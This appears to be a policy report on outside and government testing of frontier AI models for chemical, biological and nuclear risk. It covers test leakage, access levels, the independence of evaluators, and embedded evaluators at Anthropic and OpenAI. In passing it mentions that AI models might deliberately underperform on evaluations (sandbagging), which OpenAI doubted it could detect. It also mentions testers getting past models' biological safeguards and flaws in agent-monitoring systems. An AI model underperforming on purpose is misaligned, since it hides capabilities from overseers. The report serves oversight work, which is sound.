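Suppose a model scores 70% on 300 questions that developers have seen and 55% on 100 equally hard questions that they haven't. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the shared questions have probably leaked into the training data. A five-point gap would be much weaker evidence of a leak, since chance would produce a gap of at least that size about a third of the time.

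A higher score on the holdout set than on the shared questions would be more worrying, because it could mean that the developer had trained its model to do badly on the questions it knew about. There is no sign that any developer has done this, but a low score on the shared questions can't rule it out.

SecureBio doesn't give developers the answers to the private tests it runs for them. It reports only overall scores, so that a developer can't find out which tasks its model got right and optimise for them. Its terms forbid training on any part of its evaluations. It also plants canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make a leaked test easier to find.

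If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record the evaluator's questions, including the private ones, and an evaluator has difficulty stopping this alone. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot designed to prevent it. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expected the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. It would be just as useful in biology, where prompts can contain hazardous information.

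SecureBio's other main addition is to publish its own report or statement alongside the company's wherever public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It corrects its reports if it finds a mistake or changes its mind. A separate report is most useful when the two accounts differ, as they did on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, where OpenAI's figures alone gave a much more favorable picture.

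### How much access to give

People can easily disagree about what terms such as "sufficient access" mean. Charnock and colleagues tried to make them more precise by distinguishing access to the model, information about it and time. They combined these into three levels, each including everything in the level before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Question checkpoints and a version without refusals, read the model's reasoning, switch filters on and off | Train the model further, change how it selects words, see the probabilities behind its output | Inspect and alter its internal workings, examine the filters directly |
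| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, how the safeguards work and perform, statements about internal results | Detailed methods behind the internal results, tool settings | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capability | Very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

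Even Level 1 is demanding. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals, which is an important part of that level, but it had only four days with GPT-6 Astra, far less time than Level 1 requires. A new flagship model would presumably call for Level 2. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide this, and they acknowledge that they based their levels on public information about current practice.

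Deeper access can sometimes compensate for a lack of time. Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question right 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks it ten times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and would need to ask 84 times to reduce that to five. If the developer shares the probability that the model gives to each answer, the evaluator can see the 30% directly. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because the probabilities change with the reasoning and the evaluator still has to sample.

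For CBRN tests, the strongest argument for letting evaluators do more than question the model is that Level 2 access allows them to train it further to draw out its capabilities. Access to the model's internal workings might also help evaluators detect deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI doubted it could reliably catch in GPT-6 Astra. But as of January 2026, outside evaluators had tried such methods only on openly available models, so nobody knows how well they would work on a leading closed model.

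### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can see output probabilities may work out details of a model's architecture, and one with access to its internal workings might reconstruct parts of the model. Someone who learns how the filters work and where they fail has information that an attacker would want. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally pass on trade secrets. The danger is more immediate in biology, because a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would be valuable to the people the assessment is meant to stop.

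The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and to show first that they can protect it. A report by RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, matches types of outside access to security risks and proposes controls. Google supported the report.

Charnock and colleagues argue that methods from other industries can deal with most of the risk. The model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a restricted interface. Their accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record everything the evaluators do. Developers can also require confidentiality agreements and background checks, or have evaluators do the most sensitive work at the developer's premises.

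These answers are fairly convincing for the first two levels. SecureBio has already used versions without safeguards several times, so OpenAI evidently considers that risk manageable. The answers are less convincing for the third level, where a single leak could do a developer great harm and there is little experience to go on. Developers can also easily use security as an excuse, since outsiders can't easily tell a real concern from reluctance to be examined. A developer that turns down a request should therefore have to give the evaluator a specific reason, and the evaluator should be free to report the refusal.

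*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That work didn't concern CBRN risk, and the proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally, but the same arrangement could expose the biases in CBRN testing that are hardest to see from outside. An evaluator with access to the records could find out how many times the team reran a test, when it stopped elicitation and which results it left out of the system card.

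### Internal and external testing compared

| | The developer's own testing | An outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Knows its training, settings and earlier failures | Knows what the developer shares |
| Time | Can test throughout training | Often a week or two, close to release |
| Expertise | Strong in elicitation, often hires specialists in biology | Strong in its own field, can compare models from several companies |
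| Secrecy | Sensitive material can stay in the company | Needs secure access, but can keep its own questions private |
| Publication | The company decides what to publish | Can publish its own findings, except hazardous or confidential details |

The developer has the advantage in the first two rows, largely because it controls what outsiders get. It could give an evaluator more time and information for the next model, but it can't simply choose to remove its own interest in the result. This is a good reason to put more effort into improving external testing than the results so far might seem to justify.

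The shortage of expertise is harder to fix. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. If every developer asked for a month of an evaluator's time before each release, there might not be enough qualified people. The Forum also says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Its members have an interest in saying this, but it is correct for now, because an evaluator who arrives a week before release can't do what the developer's staff have been doing for months.

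Developers have promised outside tests only in flexible terms. Anthropic's policy provides for them "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer can therefore keep its promise by running a very short test, or by deciding that a test isn't feasible.

### Whether outside tests change anything

The clearest case in biology is GPT-6.2 Astra. After SecureBio's preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied a variant with stronger refusals. This changed the model's safeguards, not OpenAI's assessment of its capabilities.

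Having more time probably helped. SecureBio's final report came fifteen weekdays after it first got access to GPT-6.2, which was long enough for it to report a problem and test the updated version. Four days, as for GPT-6 Astra, would hardly have been enough for both.

The influence of outside evaluators on other releases is less clear. OpenAI bases its confidence that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to bypass its safeguards partly on "internal and external" testing followed by fixes, but doesn't separate what outsiders found from what its own staff found. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 and its summary of the work on GPT-5.6 Sol don't mention any changes OpenAI made in response.

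One explanation is that SecureBio's knowledge tests could no longer change much, because OpenAI already treated its leading models as High in biology. Further evidence that they outscore virologists only supported that decision. To change the verdict, an outsider would need evidence that a model had reached Critical, and gathering it would be hazardous and take much longer than a few days. The lack of reversals is therefore equally weak evidence that outside tests are useless and that the developer's verdicts were right.

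Readers could more easily judge the influence of outside tests if developers stated in advance which findings would lead them to delay a release or add safeguards. In their proposal for embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, and later to report on their progress. Publishing a similar reply to each pre-release biological assessment would take very little effort and would show whether the developer had acted on the findings.

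## Testing by government institutes

A government is in a stronger position to test models than SecureBio, which got only four business days with GPT-6 Astra and had no way to insist on more. A government has classified knowledge of weapons and of the people trying to get them, and secure sites where its staff can discuss both. It can fund expensive studies without asking the companies for money, and it could pass a law that gives its testers access. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Security Institute when he was prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. But for now, both the British institute and its American counterpart rely on companies to provide models voluntarily.

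Public money matters most for the slowest tests, such as laboratory trials. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One laboratory trial in 2025 cost $1.9 million. Two such trials a year would use 38% of the American budget but less than 5% of the British one.

### Sharing nuclear knowledge without revealing it

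Classified knowledge matters most in the nuclear domain. Since April 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to assess whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear proliferation.

The NNSA and Anthropic later built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. Because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its customers' conversations, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that was safe to share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial prompts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said it was already running the classifier on real traffic.

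This is a clever way to use a state's knowledge without spreading it. But the 96% measures how well a safeguard works, not how much the models knew. It also poorly predicts how the classifier would perform on real traffic, where nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student or a curious reader. Suppose one in 10,000 of these conversations is concerning, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real case, so someone would still have to check what it flags.

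### How the British institute tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute began building its testing team in November 2023 and described its methods after its first year in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its work on misuse concentrates on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyberattacks. Staff start by mapping how a capability could lead to harm, which often requires highly sensitive information about particular attack routes and the people who might use them. Access to such information gives a state evaluator an advantage over a private one in biology and chemistry as well as in the nuclear domain.

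The institutes use familiar methods: automated questions, software tasks, expert red teaming and comparisons between people with and without a model. If the imagined attacker is a novice, testers can take their prompts from recorded conversations with real novices. That should show more realistically how much help a novice would get, since Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Human experts score some answers so that staff can calibrate the language models that grade the rest.

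The institute often has little time before a release, so it was piloting three tiers of testing, much like the three levels the Frontier Model Forum describes. The first tier is quick automated tests. If these produce a worrying or surprising result, staff move on to tailored elicitation and some expert red teaming. Large jumps in capability or alarming results in the second tier lead to several weeks of full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study.

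Testing in tiers saves a lot of work, but the slow tests can't catch a dangerous model that has already passed the quick ones. If the tiers caught 80%, 90% and 95% of the dangerous models that reached them, all three together would catch only 68%. The institute calls it an open question how well results in one tier predict results in the next. It could find out by occasionally running the full set of tests on a model that had passed the first tier.

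The institute published its main biological and chemical findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. On open-ended questions, models first matched the institute's baseline for experts with doctorates in 2024, and a year later the best models beat it by up to 60%. They were also up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Safeguards had improved too. Testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The capability results agree with SecureBio's, which makes both more credible because each organisation wrote its own tests.

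After its first year, the institute considered the science "too nascent" for its tests to certify with confidence that a particular system is safe. One reason was that its staff thought they had a long way to go before they could claim to elicit nearly everything from a model that a motivated attacker could. Tests have improved since, but nobody has measured their error rates, so this caution still seems right. A company therefore can't fairly present a government test as proof that its model is safe.

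### The terms of American testing

The American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May of that year, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with it in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute.

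The American agreements allow testing before and after a release. Developers often provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of government can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, and they can test in classified settings. In principle, a weapons specialist could test an unreleased model on matters that SecureBio's staff may not know about.

CAISI announced these terms only in outline, without a minimum testing period or a list of chemical or biological tests. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for a small organisation, but outsiders can't judge any particular model from the number of evaluations.

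They have since learned even less, because the centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In August 2026 Congress began asking why. The British institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. An institute that has to keep CBRN results secret can still publish which version it tested, how long the testing lasted, and whether the result supports the developer's conclusion.

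### Common guidance for evaluators

Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members. The others are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In 2026 the network finished *Best Practice*, its first joint guidance for outside evaluators.

It covers automated tests that someone else has written. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, and check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. If they adjust their prompts, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. They should score all models in the same way but may prompt them differently, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another.

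The guidance does not cover safeguard testing, agent tasks, expert assessment, uplift studies or the interpretation of results, which are the parts of a CBRN assessment that involve the most judgement. Evaluators who follow it should produce more comparable scores, but they could still disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how individual members have gone a little further. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as CBRN datasets. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out what decision their test will inform and which results would change the next step. Developers could also benefit from the French advice.

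### How independent the institutes are

A government institute gains nothing from the launch of a particular model, so it avoids the developer's most obvious conflict of interest. But it still needs the developer's cooperation, and it answers to politicians who have their own aims.

In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. By September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1,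 saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had not lost all access, since it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The White House wanted time to secure American systems before it shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim for a model that can find software flaws, but a much weaker reason to delay biological testing, because there is no software to patch and an outbreak could spread to both countries. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But British testers had learned that a decision in Washington could end their access even if a company was willing to cooperate.

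The American centre has lost two directors. Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, but the administration pushed him out after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head. The centre also lacks a permanent basis in law, which makes it easier for an administration to reshape.

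Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a similar report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had reportedly also made the request about British testing. If both reports are right, Cairncross helps to manage American testing and has also tried to decide when Britain may run its own tests.

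Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters of the move reply that being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and money, which is plausible given how little it has now. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would struggle to notice if someone did.

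Governments also want their own companies to succeed. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, said its goal was to make sure that America continues to win, and does so responsibly. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he also said that the government wouldn't simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. The two aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when a test suggests that the country's leading model should be delayed, which is when the public most needs an independent answer.

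Staff movement between AI companies and government creates a subtler conflict of interest. Most of the people who are best at elicitation learned it at AI companies, so an institute that refused to hire them would run worse tests. Giving up shares, as Burns did, removes a financial stake but not friendships or the prospect of a well-paid job afterwards. People also move from government to AI companies; *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) notes that Matt Clifford, formerly the British prime minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. These moves don't show that either man acted improperly, but institutes could protect themselves by publishing staff interests and keeping people away from tests of a recent employer's models.

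### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 Clifford welcomed the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in non-cash commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the announcement reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute research and tools.

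Credits are less useful to the lab than the same sum in cash, because it can spend them only on the contributing company's products. They may also cost the company less than their face value, if running a model costs less than customers pay for it. The more the lab builds its research around these models, the harder it will be for the lab to do without them.

The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, but has announced no rule about who controls the findings or whether the companies may see them before publication. This probably matters little for the lab's first tasks, which are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, because companies have no obvious reason to suppress such results.

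The lab's research will also cover biological risks that AI makes possible. If its staff found that a contributor's model can help with something dangerous, they would have to publish bad news about a company whose credits and models they need for their other work. The government should settle the publication rules before that happens. It could also pass such findings to the AI Security Institute, which will receive an extra £120 million of public money, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The institute would not depend on the companies' credits, but it would still need their permission to test their next models before release.

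## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

The Biosecurity Lab will depend on credits from companies whose models it studies, and private evaluators often depend on developers even more. A developer usually chooses its outside evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see, sometimes pays for the work, and can invite someone else next time. This gives the evaluator a reason not to upset the developer, even though its staff don't work for the developer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that experts question the independence of evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own.

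### Money, access and personal ties

METR has described its ties to AI companies. According to NPR, it takes no payment from the companies or their employees and controls its research methods. But companies let it use their products without charging it for all the computing power, and METR says that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

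Refusing money therefore reduces METR's dependence on AI companies but doesn't end it, because METR can't test unreleased models unless the companies supply them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

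SecureBio does take money from developers for some assessments. It asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts nothing for other work.

Its rule against payment that depends on the results prevents a company from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator that wants repeat business still has a financial reason to avoid harsh reports. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer that renews the contract 90% of the time. Once renewed, the contract lasts ten more years on average and brings in $20 million. If one harsh report lowers the chance of the next renewal from 90% to 60%, the evaluator loses 30% of that $20 million in expected income, which is $6 million, or three years' fees.

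Banning all ties between evaluators and AI companies would be impractical. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. So it makes sense to start by stopping companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators, since those ties are the easiest to cut.

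### When bond issuers pay for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds.

Bond rating agencies didn't all switch from charging investors to charging issuers at once, so the effect can be measured. Moody's charged issuers from 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it. After it began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only in bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the agency could expect higher fees or the bonds were of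 lower quality.

The consequences were much worse in the market for mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that gave the most favourable answer. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices also contributed, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of payment alone.

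An AI developer can shop for an evaluator much as a bond issuer can shop for a credit rating, but it has less need to, because no rule requires it to get a favourable verdict. Its evaluator's mistakes are also less likely to be discovered than mistakes in rating a bond, because a bad bond eventually defaults.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex securities. Congress weakened the proposal in the final law, and regulators never introduced the system. A similar system did get a proper trial in India.

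### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited each year. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

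Under the new rules, the plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

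Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which is strong evidence that the false reports came from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest people.

Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

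Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But it does show that access alone doesn't ensure accurate reporting. Gujarat's auditors could take samples directly from a plant's chimney, which is better access than most AI evaluators get, and under the old rules they still misreported the emissions.

### What could carry over to CBRN testing

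Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would pay evaluators a fixed price for each type of assessment.

Random assignment is harder here than in Gujarat, which had many auditors who could do the same job, because few organisations can test a model for biological misuse. Suppose three are qualified, and one has to step aside because it helped the developer build its tests, as SecureBio did for Anthropic. Each of the other two would then evaluate about half of the developer's releases. Even so, under random assignment a harsh report would no longer affect whether the evaluator gets more work, so the $6 million loss in the example above would disappear.

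Repeat measurements would work well for some tests and badly for others. A second team can rerun an automated question set on the same version of the model and expect a similar score. But suppose two honest teams each run a laboratory trial with 25 novices using the model, and the true success rate is 20%. The standard error of the difference between their results is:

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.11

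The two teams' results could differ by up to about 22 percentage points even if neither made a mistake. One might report 10% and the other 30%, so a disagreement would be weak evidence that either was dishonest. The second team would learn more by regrading the first team's samples and checking its records, because both teams would then be judging the same participants' work.

Paying for accuracy is the feature of the Gujarat scheme least likely to work for AI evaluation. In Gujarat, a technician could measure a chimney's emissions, but nobody knows a model's true uplift. Paying evaluators more for agreeing with a second team would give them a reason to report the answer they expected others to give.

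The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish the plants. More honest CBRN reports might not make releases safer if the developer could still ignore them.

### Four proposals

Each proposal for AI addresses a different part of the problem. The table describes them in their simplest form.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
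| Typical test now | Developer | Developer, or the evaluator's own donors | What the developer agrees to share | Often the evaluator, after the developer checks for confidential material |
| Pooled funding | Possibly still the developer | Several companies or a government, through a common fund | No change unless the fund sets terms | Same |
| Assignment by a public body | The public body | Developer or a common fund | The body could set a minimum | The evaluator or the body |
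| Accredited auditors | Developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | The accreditation rules could set a minimum | The auditor, in a standard format |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Varies | Much of what employees see | Depends on the contract |

Anthropic supports pooled or state funding in the long term and proposed it in a policy framework in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Pooled funding means developers no longer pay evaluators directly, but if developers still choose who receives the money, evaluators still have to compete for their approval. A public body could assign evaluators instead, but it would need enough expertise to judge who is competent, and its involvement would bring in the political pressures that government institutes already face.

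Accreditation mainly guards against incompetent evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says clients can't tell which evaluators can do the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues there that people will always suspect "a pay-for-play business" of partiality, so an accreditor should supervise the auditors. Fathom campaigns for independent verification bodies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors.

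These would be useful additions, but the history of credit ratings suggests that accreditation alone isn't enough. American regulators officially recognized the main rating agencies throughout the housing boom. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would combine three of the proposals: an accreditor keeps a list of qualified evaluators, a public body assigns them, and a common fund pays them.

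### How much confidence an audit can give

Changing who selects and pays the evaluator doesn't determine how much access it gets. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

At AAL-1, the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper calls this the peak of current practice in AI and recommends it as a starting point for leading models in general. AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. The paper calls for the most advanced developers to reach this level in the near term. At AAL-3, auditors make still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important.

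"Frontier AI Auditing" considers AI Assurance Levels 3 and 4 (AAL-3 and AAL-4) not yet technically or organisationally feasible. This means that nobody, however independent, can currently certify that a developer isn't hiding a significant CBRN result. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and these organisations would gain work from more auditing, but this conclusion is unflattering to auditors.

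SecureBio's pre-release tests probably correspond to AAL-1, because they cover one model and rely on the developer to supply the right version. An auditor aiming for AAL-2 would also want to see the developer's full internal results and interview the staff who produced them. An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which each finding remains valid.

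### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first partner.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and checking whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which is at least twenty times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

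But Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Accenture advertises these experts to its clients, along with a cybersecurity product the two companies launched together. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

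If Accenture's evaluators reported that a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, they could hurt their own firm's sales. This conflict of interest is worse than depending on a fee, because it would remain even if a common fund paid for the evaluation. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate, a condition that Accenture doesn't meet on any plain reading.

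Accenture's size is an advantage because it could survive losing one client, which a small non-profit might not. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, so it doesn't depend on selling Claude. Working with both companies reduces one conflict of interest but creates another, because Accenture would be judging one supplier while selling its rival's products.

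Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem, saying that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent and that the money should eventually come from other sources. But NPR points out that neither company addressed their other business together in its press release. The companies could at least publish which Accenture staff work on sales of Claude, keep those staff away from the evaluation, and ensure that evaluators' pay doesn't depend on the partnership's revenue.

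### What has begun since

The most substantial arrangement so far is between Anthropic and METR. Anthropic said on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. METR had planned to use its own funds for this work.

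Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it sought.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without approval. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, has the lowest level. Its review is narrow and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so the evaluator with the most relevant expertise in biology has the weakest rights.

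SecureBio's rule that developers can't remove unfavourable findings covers its assessments of models, but may not cover its reviews of companies' reports. Still, a company that can refuse permission to publish has more power than one that can only redact. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review, and it allowed SecureBio to publish a pilot review of the previous report.

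There is less to report about Accenture. In October, Anthropic described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as being at an early stage.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data. The first assessments examine whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, not whether a member of the public could misuse them for CBRN weapons.

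Each organisation has different terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't ask it to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

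TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, because the projects are short and OpenAI limits whom the evaluators can talk to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also called the work a retreat from the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support most of the criticism. On this evidence, OpenAI has begun useful outside reviews but hasn't yet matched Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

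### Closer access and the risk of capture

People who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions and want to keep its staff's goodwill. This is called capture, and it can happen without a bribe or even a fee. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners can be captured too. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found examiners too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. This happened even though the examiners had public salaries and legal powers, which METR doesn't have.

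Even a partly captured evaluator may be worth having. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's assessment contains a serious hidden flaw. An evaluator outside the company finds 20% of such flaws and reports them all. One embedded in the company finds 70% but, out of loyalty, reports only 60% of those, so it reveals 42% of all such flaws. Neither raises false alarms.

| Evaluator | Flaws reported | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
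|---|---|---|
| Outside the company | 20% | 26% |
| Embedded, partly captured | 42% | 20% |
| Embedded, fully honest | 70% | 11% |

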